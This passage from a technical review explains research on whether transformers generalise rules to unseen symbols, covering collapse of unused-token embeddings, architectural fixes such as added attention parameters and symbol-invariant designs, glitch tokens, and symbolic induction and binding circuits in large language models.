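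Training on A → A changes M so that it turns e_A into something closer to e_A. This raises A's score for the input A by an amount proportional to (e_A · e_A)², which is 1 for vectors of length 1. The same change raises D's score for the input D in proportion to (e_A · e_D)². Random vectors are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, and this square averages 1 divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, D's score rises about 1% as much as A's, and with 1,000 about 0.1%, so learning to copy A, B and C barely helps the network copy D.

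According to the theorem, as the embedding dimension grows, the initial drop in error on the unseen symbol shrinks to zero, even though error on the training symbols still falls. The theorem covers only the very start of training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning to copy D later. But experiments suggest that the problem persists, because transformers got worse at copying unseen symbols as their embedding dimension increased, whereas larger models usually do better.

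### Two extra numbers in each attention head

Both proofs led to proposed changes to the architecture. Boix-Adserà and colleagues add two trainable numbers, a and b, to every attention head. a affects which tokens the head attends to, and b affects what it outputs.

A head normally scores a pair of positions by computing xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at those positions and W is a learned matrix. Replacing W with W + aI, where I is the identity matrix, adds a(xᵢ · xⱼ) to the score. Two copies of a token have a large dot product, so a positive a directs attention towards matching tokens, and the head no longer has to learn this comparison through W. This makes the match grid easier to use, which should move the 2×2 matrix further from singular and so reduce the number of examples needed.

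The second number, b, changes the matrix M from the copying proof to M + bI. If the input is D, this adds b(e_D · e_D) = b to D's score, while other tokens gain almost nothing because their vectors are nearly perpendicular to e_D. Training on A, B and C raises b, which also raises D's score when D is the input. The researchers prove that, with this change, error on the unseen symbol falls from the start of training, whatever the embedding size.

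This repair closely resembles Marcus's example of a network that represents identity by connecting each input unit to its corresponding output unit in the same way. The identity matrix builds in those connections, and b sets their strength. The designers supply the copying operation, but the model must still learn when to use it. This is much less help than giving it the rule for a particular task. It is not always enough, as Lazić and colleagues found when a problem contained several unseen symbols.

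On several template tasks, the modified transformers needed about a tenth as much data. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained GPT-2 from scratch on two collections of Wikipedia articles. The changes added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training text | Ordinary GPT-2 | With a and b added |
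|---|---|---|
| Wikitext2 | 64.00 | 60.46 |
| Wikitext103 | 16.83 | 16.40 |

Perplexity fell by about 5.5% on the first collection and 2.6% on the second, a reasonable improvement for so few added parameters. Ordinary text contains many repeated names and terms, so a model that can match and copy tokens more easily may well predict it better. But the comparison doesn't show that the improvement came from handling new symbols, and such a small change in perplexity is weak evidence about reasoning.

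### What pretraining gave GPT-2

A pretrained model might acquire something like these extra numbers without anyone adding them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to distinguish αβα from αββ, the same two patterns the infants heard in 1999. The pretrained model had a lower error on new symbols than an identical model that started from random weights.

The proposed explanation is that pretraining on ordinary text may have left GPT-2 with attention heads that were already good at finding matching tokens, so fine-tuning would only have had to use them. In several heads of the pretrained model, the matrix W had unusually large values along its diagonal. A diagonal entry multiplies a component of one vector by the same component of the other, so a strong diagonal makes the head's score behave much like a dot product, as adding aI does.

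The researchers present this as a possibility. They didn't test it directly by weakening the diagonals to see whether the advantage disappeared. Some of the advantage could also come from better embeddings. Pretraining had shaped the embeddings of the held-out symbols used to test the pretrained model, while the other model's test symbols had untrained embeddings. The T5 experiments lend this explanation some support, since pretrained T5 did worse than an untrained network when its new words had random embeddings.

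### Guarantees for a growing alphabet

A template has a fixed length, but real problems often vary in length. A longer plan, for example, may involve more objects as well as more actions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) had already given conditions under which a transformer trained on short inputs will succeed on longer ones. Meeting them depends on whether the task can be written as a program in C-RASP, a small language built around counting. Counting suits transformers because attention can spread evenly over a text and so measure how common something is. But the framework assumes that training and test use the same alphabet.

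*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction with an extended language, C*-RASP. The language divides the alphabet into a fixed part, such as the names of actions, and a part that can grow, such as the names of objects. A program can check whether a token is the action "pick", but not whether it is a particular ball. For example, to check that a robot can pick up a ball in a room, the program looks for a statement that places a ball in a room and tests whether both the ball and the room match those in the action. Because the program can only compare objects, by testing whether two are the same or whether their numbers differ by a fixed amount, it works for any objects, like a template.

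If a C*-RASP program exists for a task, their theorem guarantees that a certain idealised learner will eventually generalise. The learner selects the simplest transformer that is correct on every input up to length m/2 that uses at most m/2 of the object names. Once m passes some threshold, the selected transformer is correct on all inputs up to length m, with the larger set of names. The proof works because the assumptions leave only a finite number of possible algorithms, and longer training inputs rule out the wrong ones until only correct ones remain. The theorem doesn't specify how large the threshold is.

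These new object names already have trained embeddings. Sarrof and colleagues suggest numbering the objects and adding a random offset to the numbers in each training example. If training examples have up to 100 objects but the test will have 200, the offsets ensure that all 200 embeddings are trained. The test differs from training in the number of different objects in one problem. The learner is also restricted to transformers whose computations depend on differences between object numbers, not on the numbers themselves. The theorem therefore assumes much of the independence from particular symbols that Boix-Adserà and colleagues' transformer learns from varied data.

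Sarrof and colleagues apply the theory to checking whether a plan works. One domain involves adding coloured balls to bags and removing them. If a colour can be added only when it is absent and removed only when it is present, a program can determine whether a bag contains red by counting how often red was added and removed. If the rules also permit actions that have no effect, such as adding red when it is already present, the counts are not enough, because the program has to find the last action that affected red. C*-RASP can't express this, so the theory predicts failure on longer plans.

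A puzzle called Lights Out, in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, is harder still. Whether a light is on depends on whether the number of relevant presses is odd or even, which C*-RASP also can't express. But the puzzle can instead be described with a separate action for each on-off combination of the lights that a press affects. Pressing a corner light, which affects three lights, then needs eight actions instead of one. Each action has a fixed set of lights that it switches on and a fixed set that it switches off, so counting works again.

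The researchers trained small transformers with GPT-2's architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. The models did well where a C*-RASP program exists, including when the plan length stayed at 100 and only the number of objects grew. Accuracy fell with length in the version of the colours task that permits pointless actions. On Lights Out, accuracy was no better than chance with the usual description and perfect with the expanded one. The number of lights never changed, so new symbols can't have caused the failure with the usual description. The change of description wouldn't matter to a person who understood the puzzle, but it determines whether this kind of transformer can learn a general way to check the answer.

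The theory covers transformers that answer without writing out their reasoning, and it excludes the rotary position encodings that many current models use. Sarrof and colleagues also point out that checking a plan is a different problem from producing one. Their negative results therefore don't limit what models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro can do, since it wrote tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning for some of its plans.

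## Experiments with tokens that were never trained

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a small change to attention lets a simple transformer start learning to copy one unseen symbol. A logic problem may contain 20 unseen symbols, and the solver has to distinguish them. Lazić and colleagues trained transformers on logic problems and found that ordinary training makes the output vectors of unused tokens nearly identical, so a model can hardly tell two new symbols apart. When they prevented this, transformers solved problems in which every symbol was new.

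### Logic problems with new symbols

Each problem consists of some rules, some facts and a query. For example:

- Rules: If A and B then C. If B then A.
- Fact: B.
- Query: C?

B is a fact, so the second rule gives A. A and B then give C, the query, by the first rule, so the answer is yes. This method, called forward chaining, keeps applying rules until it reaches the query or can't add anything new. If it stops without reaching the query, the answer is no. It works the same way for any symbols. The models learned to write out every step before answering, so they had to copy symbols as well as match them.

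Lazić and colleagues trained 10-layer transformers with 60 to 75 million weights from scratch on freshly generated problems. Each problem had 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules. Each symbol was a single token, drawn from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600. The vocabulary also included 100 reserved tokens that never appeared in training. They then tested each model on three sets of 2,048 problems. In the first set, every symbol had appeared in training. In the second, a reserved token replaced the query symbol, and in the third, reserved tokens replaced every symbol.

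Some of the models had copy attention, a set of extra attention heads near the output. A copy head adds the original input vector of the token it attends to to the model's final vector, without transforming it as an ordinary head would. This raises that token's score. Copy attention is a version of Boix-Adserà and colleagues' fix for copying, but it uses separate attention heads.

All the models did well with familiar symbols. The table summarises how they did on the two tests with new ones.

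| Token vectors during training | Without copy attention | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails both tests | Passes with a new query after training on 9,600 symbols; fails when all symbols are new |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Passes both, given enough training symbols | Passes both, with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Passes both, given enough training symbols | Passes both, with less need for many training symbols |
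| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps only | Fails once the resetting stops | Passes both, except after training on 150 symbols |

The standard transformer's errors show that it had learned never to write a reserved token. In one problem, U was the new symbol, the only fact was "enchanting", one rule was "If enchanting then U", and the query was U. The model copied the rule as "If enchanting then perfect", later as "If enchanting then ugliest", and then answered no. When the new symbol was among the facts, the model often left it out. It still did something like forward chaining, but with the wrong symbols.

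Copy attention fixed this when only the query was new, and only if the training data were varied enough. Early in training, the models with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols could all copy a new query symbol into their reasoning, but by the end only the model with 9,600 still could. None of the models with copy attention and normally trained vectors could handle problems made entirely of new symbols.

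### Why the vectors of unused tokens become alike

At each training step, the algorithm raises the correct token's score by moving its output vector towards the model's final vector, and lowers every other token's score by moving its output vector away. Reserved tokens never appear in the training text, so they are never correct and their vectors only move away, all in much the same direction.

Suppose two reserved tokens start with the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If training adds (0, 0, −3) to both, they become (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3), and their similarity rises to 0.9. The distance between them hasn't changed, but the component they share now makes up most of each vector.

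Researchers already knew about this common direction. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traced a similar effect on rare words to the part of training that pushes their vectors away when other words are correct. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used the direction to find tokens that had rarely or never appeared in the training data of deployed models.

Weight decay can also reduce the distance between two unused tokens. Lazić and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between their output vectors by at most

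1 − λη + ηr²p.

η is the learning rate, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. r is the greatest length that the model's final vector can have, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. The term λη comes from weight decay, which shrinks both vectors and therefore the distance between them. The term ηr²p allows for the possibility that training pushes the two tokens by slightly different amounts.

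If η = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and r²p = 0.001, then λη = 0.001 and ηr²p = 0.0001, which makes the factor 0.9991. After 1,000 steps the distance is at most 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 41%, of its initial value, and after 5,000 steps it is at most about 1%.

The formula guarantees shrinkage only if r²p is smaller than λ. This is realistic for a model that fits its data well, because such a model gives unused tokens a probability close to zero. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales internal vectors to a standard size and so keeps r from growing. The bound is slightly loose, because training pushes down the score of the higher-scoring unused token harder, which brings the two tokens' scores closer together. With small steps, the equations in the proof therefore give a factor of 1 − λη or less, whatever p is.

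The proof covers plain gradient descent, but Lazić and colleagues observed the same collapse with AdamW, the more complicated method most developers use to train transformers. Unused tokens became much more alike than used ones, especially in models with layer normalisation, and stronger weight decay made the effect worse. It also happened without weight decay, when the formula doesn't guarantee any shrinkage. The shared push can explain this, since it raises the similarity of two vectors without bringing them closer.

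### Why several new symbols are harder than one

These models use the same vector for a token's embedding and unembedding, so the collapse affects both input and output. Consider the problem "If U1 then U2. Fact: U1. Query: U2?", where both symbols are new. Attention finds a symbol by comparing vectors, so a head that should match U1 will match U2 almost as well. The model can no longer easily distinguish this rule from "If U1 then U1".

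Boix-Adserà and colleagues' repair doesn't solve this problem because it relies on different tokens having nearly perpendicular vectors. If U1 and U2 have vectors of length 1 and a similarity of 0.9, a repair that adds b to the score of U1 also adds 0.9b to the score of U2. Copy attention has the same weakness, but it probably works when only the query is new because there is then just one unfamiliar token to find.

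### Freezing the vectors

Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so reserved tokens start out as easy to tell apart as any others. Freezing all the token vectors at these starting values keeps them distinguishable and stops the model from storing anything about a particular symbol in its vector. With frozen vectors, models solved problems made entirely of reserved tokens even without copy attention.

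This result is stronger evidence for an abstract rule than T5's success with held-out letters. No training text contained these symbols, and the model had to match them, copy them and combine several rules to reach an answer. Each new symbol's vector was random, so similarity to familiar symbols can't explain the result.

Lazić and colleagues trained some models with only the vectors of the logic symbols frozen, while those of words such as "if" and "then" were trained as usual. They expected these models to generalise at least as well as models with all their vectors frozen, but they generalised worse, for reasons that remain unexplained.

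Freezing the vectors is also a poor choice for a general language model, which needs to learn that some words are alike. When the researchers trained small transformers (4 to 16 layers) on ordinary web text, freezing made the models' predictions considerably worse. Copy attention made them slightly better, so it could be useful even when new tokens are rare.

### Resetting the vectors

Another remedy, active forgetting, lets the vectors train but periodically replaces them with new random ones. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* to help English models learn other languages. They reset only RoBERTa's token vectors, every 1,000 steps during pretraining. They then froze the rest of the network and trained new vectors on just five million tokens of another language.

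On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the models averaged 62.7% accuracy across languages, compared with 53.3% for models with ordinary pretraining. Accuracy in Thai rose from 35.3% to 59.7%, while accuracy in English fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network can't rely on shortcuts tied to particular vectors if its vectors keep changing.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied how the ability to handle new tokens develops during training. A reader who sees "the gluck is wug" can tell from the word order that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. The researchers gave BERT models sentences of this form with random vectors in place of the two words, then tested whether a small classifier could tell the noun from the adjective using the models' internal vectors. Accuracy rose early in pretraining but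 later fell to chance. The models also came to rely more on each word's usual part of speech. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", they increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective despite its position.

A small transformer trained on an artificial version of the task lost the ability in the same way. Resetting the vectors every 1,000 steps preserved the ability almost perfectly but also prevented the network from memorising facts about common words. Anand and colleagues therefore tried temporary forgetting, in which the resets stop partway through training. The network then memorised the classes of common words and still used word order for rare and new ones. Stronger weight decay, which earlier researchers had proposed as a way to preserve the use of context, did not have this effect.

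Temporary forgetting worked less well in the logic experiments. Accuracy on new symbols collapsed soon after the resets stopped, unless the model had copy attention, in which case it stayed high for all but the smallest set of training symbols. The reserved tokens had again become alike, with a similarity of about 0.9, but the copy heads' attention was apparently sharp enough to distinguish them.

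Lazić and colleagues tested reserved tokens, whose output vectors had changed throughout training, whereas Anand and colleagues inserted fresh random vectors. The fresh vectors had had no chance to collapse, yet ordinarily trained networks still failed, so collapse can't be the only problem. The rest of the network probably comes to depend on features that only trained vectors have, as T5 seemed to do when Kim and colleagues gave it new embeddings. Resetting helps with both problems because it keeps the vectors distinct and repeatedly forces the network to work with unfamiliar ones.

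A pretrained model can acquire some of this ability through fine-tuning. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, each time replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors and then restoring the originals. The model became much better at simple logical arguments that contained a new term, and stayed about as good at those with familiar terms. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text didn't help with the new terms.

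### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models have 99 unused tokens, which developers can use for their own purposes. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar these tokens' vectors are and compared them with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens.

| Gemma 3 model | Average similarity, unused tokens | Average similarity, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.78 | 0.09 |
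| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Unused tokens are more alike than ordinary ones in all four models, but the collapse is severe only in the smallest. The larger models also have longer token vectors, which leave more room for differences.

Lazić and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems with 80 symbols. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. The test problems used the same symbols as the fine-tuning, so the experiment measures how quickly the model learns to use the tokens, not whether it can apply a rule to new ones. The delay could arise because the unused tokens have similar vectors, or because those vectors lack what pretraining adds to the vectors of words and letters. Starting the unused tokens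 from distinct random vectors would help separate these explanations.

Untrained vectors that stay distinct can also destabilize training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models whose developers reserved tokens for marking the parts of a conversation. The tokens kept their random starting vectors until a later stage of training began to use them. The mismatch between these vectors and the trained ones made training unstable in the larger model but not in the smaller one. The developers solved this by starting each token from the average of the vectors for the pieces of its name. They then trained only the input vectors and the output layer for 100 steps before resuming normal training.

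Averaging over the whole vocabulary is a worse starting point because it gives every new token the same vector. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that fine-tuning did not fully separate tokens that started this way. Kim and colleagues had seen a similar problem with new words in T5.

### A transformer that ignores names

Varied data and resets encourage a network to treat symbols alike, but they don't guarantee it. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) designed the Symbol-Invariant Transformer so that renaming the symbols in the input changes the answer only by the same renaming.

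The network makes a separate view of the input for each symbol. In the view for a given symbol, one fixed token marks that symbol and another marks all the other symbols. The formula "a and not b" has two views:

- View for a: THIS and not OTHER
- View for b: OTHER and not THIS

Renaming a and b to x and y doesn't change the two views. The same weights process every view, so the network doesn't need to learn anything about x or y, and a new symbol only adds another view.

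A single view is not enough for most problems because it doesn't distinguish between the other symbols. In the view for a, for example, the formula "b or c" becomes "OTHER or OTHER". The network therefore averages the views' internal vectors at each position, except where a symbol occurs in the input, where it uses the vector from that symbol's own view. For output, it takes each symbol's score from that symbol's own view and averages the scores of ordinary tokens, such as "and", over all the views.

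Renaming can only change the order of the views, and neither the shared weights nor the averages depend on that order. So if M is the network, x the input and f a renaming, then M(f(x)) = f(M(x)). This means that renaming the symbols and then solving the problem gives the same result as solving the problem and then renaming the symbols in the answer.

Işık and Li tested the network on two tasks: finding true or false values that make a logical formula true, and finding a sequence of events that satisfies a formula about time, such as "a holds until b". To test for reliance on names, they rewrote the training data so that symbols always made their first appearance in the answers in the same order. An ordinary transformer's accuracy on the first task fell from 95.6% to 41.6%, while the Symbol-Invariant Transformer scored 98.0%.

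They also trained networks on formulas with up to five symbols and tested them on longer formulas with up to ten. On the first task, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer scored 95.1%, outperforming even an ordinary transformer trained on all ten symbols. An earlier method, from *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Gol, 2024), scored 77.7%. That method gives all the symbols one shared, trained vector and adds a random part to tell them apart, with new random values at every training step. On the second task, the methods scored about the same, and the Symbol-Invariant Transformer reached 90.5%. Işık and Li think the main difficulty in that task was reasoning about time rather than the relations between symbols.

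OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that the company has since replaced, scored 99.5% on the first task and 81.5% on the second. It took about 37 seconds per problem on the second task, while the much smaller Symbol-Invariant Transformer took milliseconds.

Işık and Li measured consistency by renaming the symbols in a problem in many ways, undoing the renaming in each answer and counting how many different answers remained. The score is 100% if all the answers agree and 0% if they all differ. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer scored 100%, as the theorem requires. On the first task with five symbols, GPT-5.2 scored 1%, though the researchers had turned off its reasoning for this test to save money. Many formulas have several correct solutions, so inconsistent answers aren't necessarily wrong. With a tenth of the training data, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer still scored 100% for consistency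 but solved only 70.4% of the problems.

The design uses extra time and memory because the network has to process every view. With ten symbols, the average time per problem on the first task rose from 3.4 to 5.1 milliseconds. On the second task, memory use rose from 1.9 gigabytes with five symbols to 3.9 gigabytes with ten. A computer program or a mathematical proof can contain hundreds of variables, which would make the method impractical in its present form. The network also can't introduce a variable that isn't in the input, as programmers often need to do.

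Developers can convert an existing transformer to this design. Işık and Li converted small transformers already trained on formulas with five symbols, and one more pass through the training data was enough to make them work with ten symbols. The converted network scored 85.9% on the second task but only 70.1% on the first, because this simple conversion leaves out the attention that combines the views.

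The guarantee also requires someone to specify which tokens are interchangeable. This is easy in logic, but names in ordinary text usually carry meaning. Işık and colleagues point out that a program might treat "electricity bill" and "water bill" the same way, but a reader needs to tell them apart.

### New names in ordinary use

Users rarely give a language model an untrained token, because even a new name usually consists of familiar tokens. This was probably true of the random names in the planning problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved. The failures with reserved tokens therefore matter mainly to developers who add tokens to a trained model, and they are weak evidence about how a model will handle a made-up word or variable name.

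Developers often build a vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training, and models can fail to repeat them. Land and Bartolo looked for such tokens in a wide range of open models by checking whether each model could repeat them. They typically confirmed problems with 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200 such tokens, including the well-known "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary came from its own training data, had only 10.

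Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They counted a token as faulty if the model failed at least one of these tasks, which happened for 12% to 20% of the tokens. This definition is broad, since a model can miscount the letters in a familiar word. They then replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the models. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average, so the models could usually do the tasks when they received the same string as different tokens.

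But the choice of pieces mattered. On three of the models, splitting each faulty token into the two parts it was built from when the vocabulary was made fixed only 38% to 44% of them. Tang and colleagues got their much better results by testing several spellings of each token and choosing the one that worked best.

Symbols made of several familiar tokens also cause problems. Lazić and colleagues trained models on logic problems whose symbols were made-up words, with one token per letter. The longest words had two, three, four or five letters, depending on the model. The models did well on new words of the lengths they had trained on, but worse on words one letter longer. Those trained on words of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer words short. Those trained on words of up to four or five letters did worse when the query began with the same letters as another symbol, as "abcde"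 and "abcdf" do. Every letter had a well-trained vector, so the collapse can't explain these errors.

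## Circuits that represent variables, and the training data that produce them

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, can read two examples of a pattern made from random tokens and complete a third with 95% accuracy (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*). They also found attention heads in the model that represent a token's role in the pattern, largely independently of which token it is. Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out where such representations come from, and found that varied training data mattered much more than the architecture (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*).

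### One prompt and three kinds of attention head

A typical prompt has three lines, with ^ as a separator:

- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

The complete lines follow the pattern ABA, so the next token should be ks. If they had followed ABB, it would be ixe. The 1999 infant experiments used the same two patterns. All of these tokens appeared in Llama's pretraining data, but they are arbitrary and no two lines share a token, so knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help.

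In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last token of each complete line with the tokens before it. The second iac matches the first token, and the heads pass on the position of the match instead of the token itself. The vector at the second iac now contains something like "same as the first token", which is role A. In an ABB line, the last token would match the second token and get role B.

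Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers act at the final separator, where the model has to predict the next token. They attend to the last token of each complete line and copy its role. Both lines end in role A, so the model predicts role A for the next token, but it hasn't yet selected the token itself.

In the late layers, retrieval heads turn the role back into a token. They find ks, the token with role A in the unfinished line, and copy it to the output, much as a computer program follows a memory address to the value stored there.

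### Separating a token from its role

To test this account, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same token has different roles.

| | ABA prompt | ABB prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Unfinished line | ks ixe | ixe ks |
| Correct answer | ks | ks |

Both prompts have the answer ks, and their examples end in the same tokens, but iac and ptest have role A in the ABA prompt and role B in the ABB prompt. The researchers ran the model on the ABB prompt and recorded the output of one attention head. They then ran it on the ABA prompt and replaced that head's output with the recorded one. If the head represents a token, the answer should stay the same, because the token is the same in both prompts. If it represents a role, the model should treat "ks ixe" as the start of an ABB line,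 and its answer should shift towards ixe.

The test for retrieval heads used two prompts with the same pattern and swapped only the tokens in the unfinished line. A head should change the answer if it carries the token itself, but not if it carries the role.

The effects appeared where the account predicts. Replacing early-layer outputs at the end of each example changed the role, as did replacing middle-layer outputs at the final separator. The late layers carried the token. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 attention heads had a significant effect.

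The researchers also removed heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or heads from the same layers with the smallest effects, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same result. This shows that the model fails without the components that seem to carry the rule, which is the kind of evidence Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found missing from ordinary tests.

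A simple classifier trained to read the role from the heads' outputs with one set of tokens was about 98% accurate with a completely different set. But the roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs also contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues think the model probably carries out only an approximate version of the three steps. The roles were also less clear in problems that the model got wrong.

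A further test used four-token patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, to examine how the symbolic induction heads, which carry out the middle step, find the right place to look. They could use either the variable that came just before or the position within the line. Their internal vectors fitted position better, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.73 compared with 0.33 and 0.29. The heads therefore seem to line up the examples like rows of a table and read the last column. This works for any tokens, but it might not work if the examples had different lengths.

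### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues looked for the same heads in 13 models from four families. With ten examples in the prompt, the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were almost perfect, and all of them had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had no robust symbol abstraction heads. Boix-Adserà and colleagues had shown that GPT-2 can learn to distinguish these patterns through fine-tuning, but it lacks the ability to pick them up from a prompt. A small network can acquire that ability when trained on suitable data. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model, trained on sequences made from abstract templates, learned to continue them correctly.

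Llama 3.1 70B also went through three similar stages on letter-string analogies and on verbal analogies, such as "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic : ?", but it didn't always use the same heads. The symbolic induction heads that mattered most for synonyms tended to matter least for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63). The model seems to reuse one strategy with partly different components, rather than one general mechanism for handling variables. The letter strings used the ordinary alphabet, so the experiment doesn't show whether the circuit would work on the scrambled alphabets that GPT-4 failed on.

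Taylor Webb is an author of both the Llama study and the one on training from scratch, so an independent check is useful. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found the three stages in smaller models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. With one ABA example in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B was right only 17% of the time, but the circuit was already detectable. When Wessel replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads with outputs recorded from a ten-example prompt, accuracy rose to 88%.

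The replacement even worked on prompts with no examples. The prompt "ks ^ ixe ^" has no correct continuation, and without the replacement, Gemma almost never continued it as an ABA line. It did so 56% of the time when the replacement outputs came from a prompt with ten ABA examples. When they came from ABB examples, it continued the same line as ABB 73% of the time. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a circuit the model already has instead of building a new one.

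Wessel also tested how much the middle step depends on particular tokens, by taking the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from prompts that shared no tokens with the target. In Llama 3.1 8B, these outputs raised accuracy on ABA to 83%, the same as outputs from a prompt with matching tokens. They had 69% of the effect of matching-token outputs in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3-4B. So the rule is almost independent of the tokens in Llama and partly depends on them in the other two models.

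### Is the rule tied to the format of the prompt?

The symbolic induction heads are almost the same heads that produce function vectors. A function vector is a sum of head outputs, averaged over many prompts, that makes a model perform a task without examples when added to the model's internal vectors. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the measures used to identify the two kinds of heads. When Wessel added a function vector for the ABA pattern to Gemma, the model followed that pattern 86% of the time on lines without examples. This fell to 13% when Wessel also removed the retrieval heads. The vector apparently supplies the rule, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to apply it.

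In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared function vectors for the same concept taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the model represented the concept in almost unrelated ways in the two formats. Other attention heads represented it more consistently across formats, but they were mostly not the heads that drove the model's performance. If the same is true of ABA and ABB, a model could have a rule that works for any token but only in familiar prompt formats.

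*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that ordinary induction heads, helped by heads that recognise similar contexts, can account for how models learn nested, repeating sequences from a prompt without using abstract roles. An ordinary induction head looks for a previous occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. In this simple form, these heads can't solve the ABA problem, because ks has not occurred before. The study leaves open whether its circuit could learn abstract relations. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.11) between being an ordinary induction head and being a symbolic one, so the two accounts probably describe different parts of the model.

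### How a model links a token to its role

A retrieval head can find ks only if the model has already linked ks to role A. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this kind of link in everyday sentences. One of their prompts says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which person.

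They propose that the model adds the same vector, called a binding identifier, to the representations of Alice and France, and a different one to those of Bob and Thailand. When asked about Bob, the model selects the country with Bob's identifier. The identifier depends on whether a pair comes first or second, not on the names in it, so it acts much like a variable.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over many prompts. They then used it to swap the identifiers on the countries in LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, without changing the countries themselves. If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the original sentences.

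| Identifiers swapped on | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the identifiers on only the people or only the countries broke the links, and swapping both restored them. Replacing the estimated difference with random vectors had almost no effect, so the result didn't come just from disturbing the model. Identifiers taken from one task also worked in others. Feng and Steinhardt found these identifiers in every sufficiently large model from the two families they tested, although one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

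The identifiers are less dependable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models on ten binding tasks and found that retrieval by a pair's place in the list works well near the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models compensate with two other mechanisms that give sharper signals. A language model's binding again looks like an approximation of a computer's memory addressing, which stays precise throughout a list.

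Adding an identifier to a token works in a transformer because each token has its own vector. If one vector has to store several tokens, adding them doesn't preserve which token has which role. Suppose the numbers 2 and 7 have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the roles "first" and "second" also have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding all four vectors gives (2, 2) for both the list 2, 7 and the list 7, 2.

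A tensor product avoids this by multiplying every component of a number's vector by every component of its role's vector, which gives a grid. The grid for 2 in first place is 1 0 / 0 0, and the grid for 7 in second place is 0 0 / 0 1. Adding them gives 1 0 / 0 1 for the list 2, 7. The list 7, 2 becomes 0 1 / 1 0. To find the number in first place, a network only has to multiply the grid by the vector for "first".

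In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested whether real networks store information this way. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse lists of six numbers, then replaced each network's internal vector with one calculated from a tensor product formula. The networks still produced the right list 99.97% of the time. In three language models processing simple sentences, the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the internal vectors.

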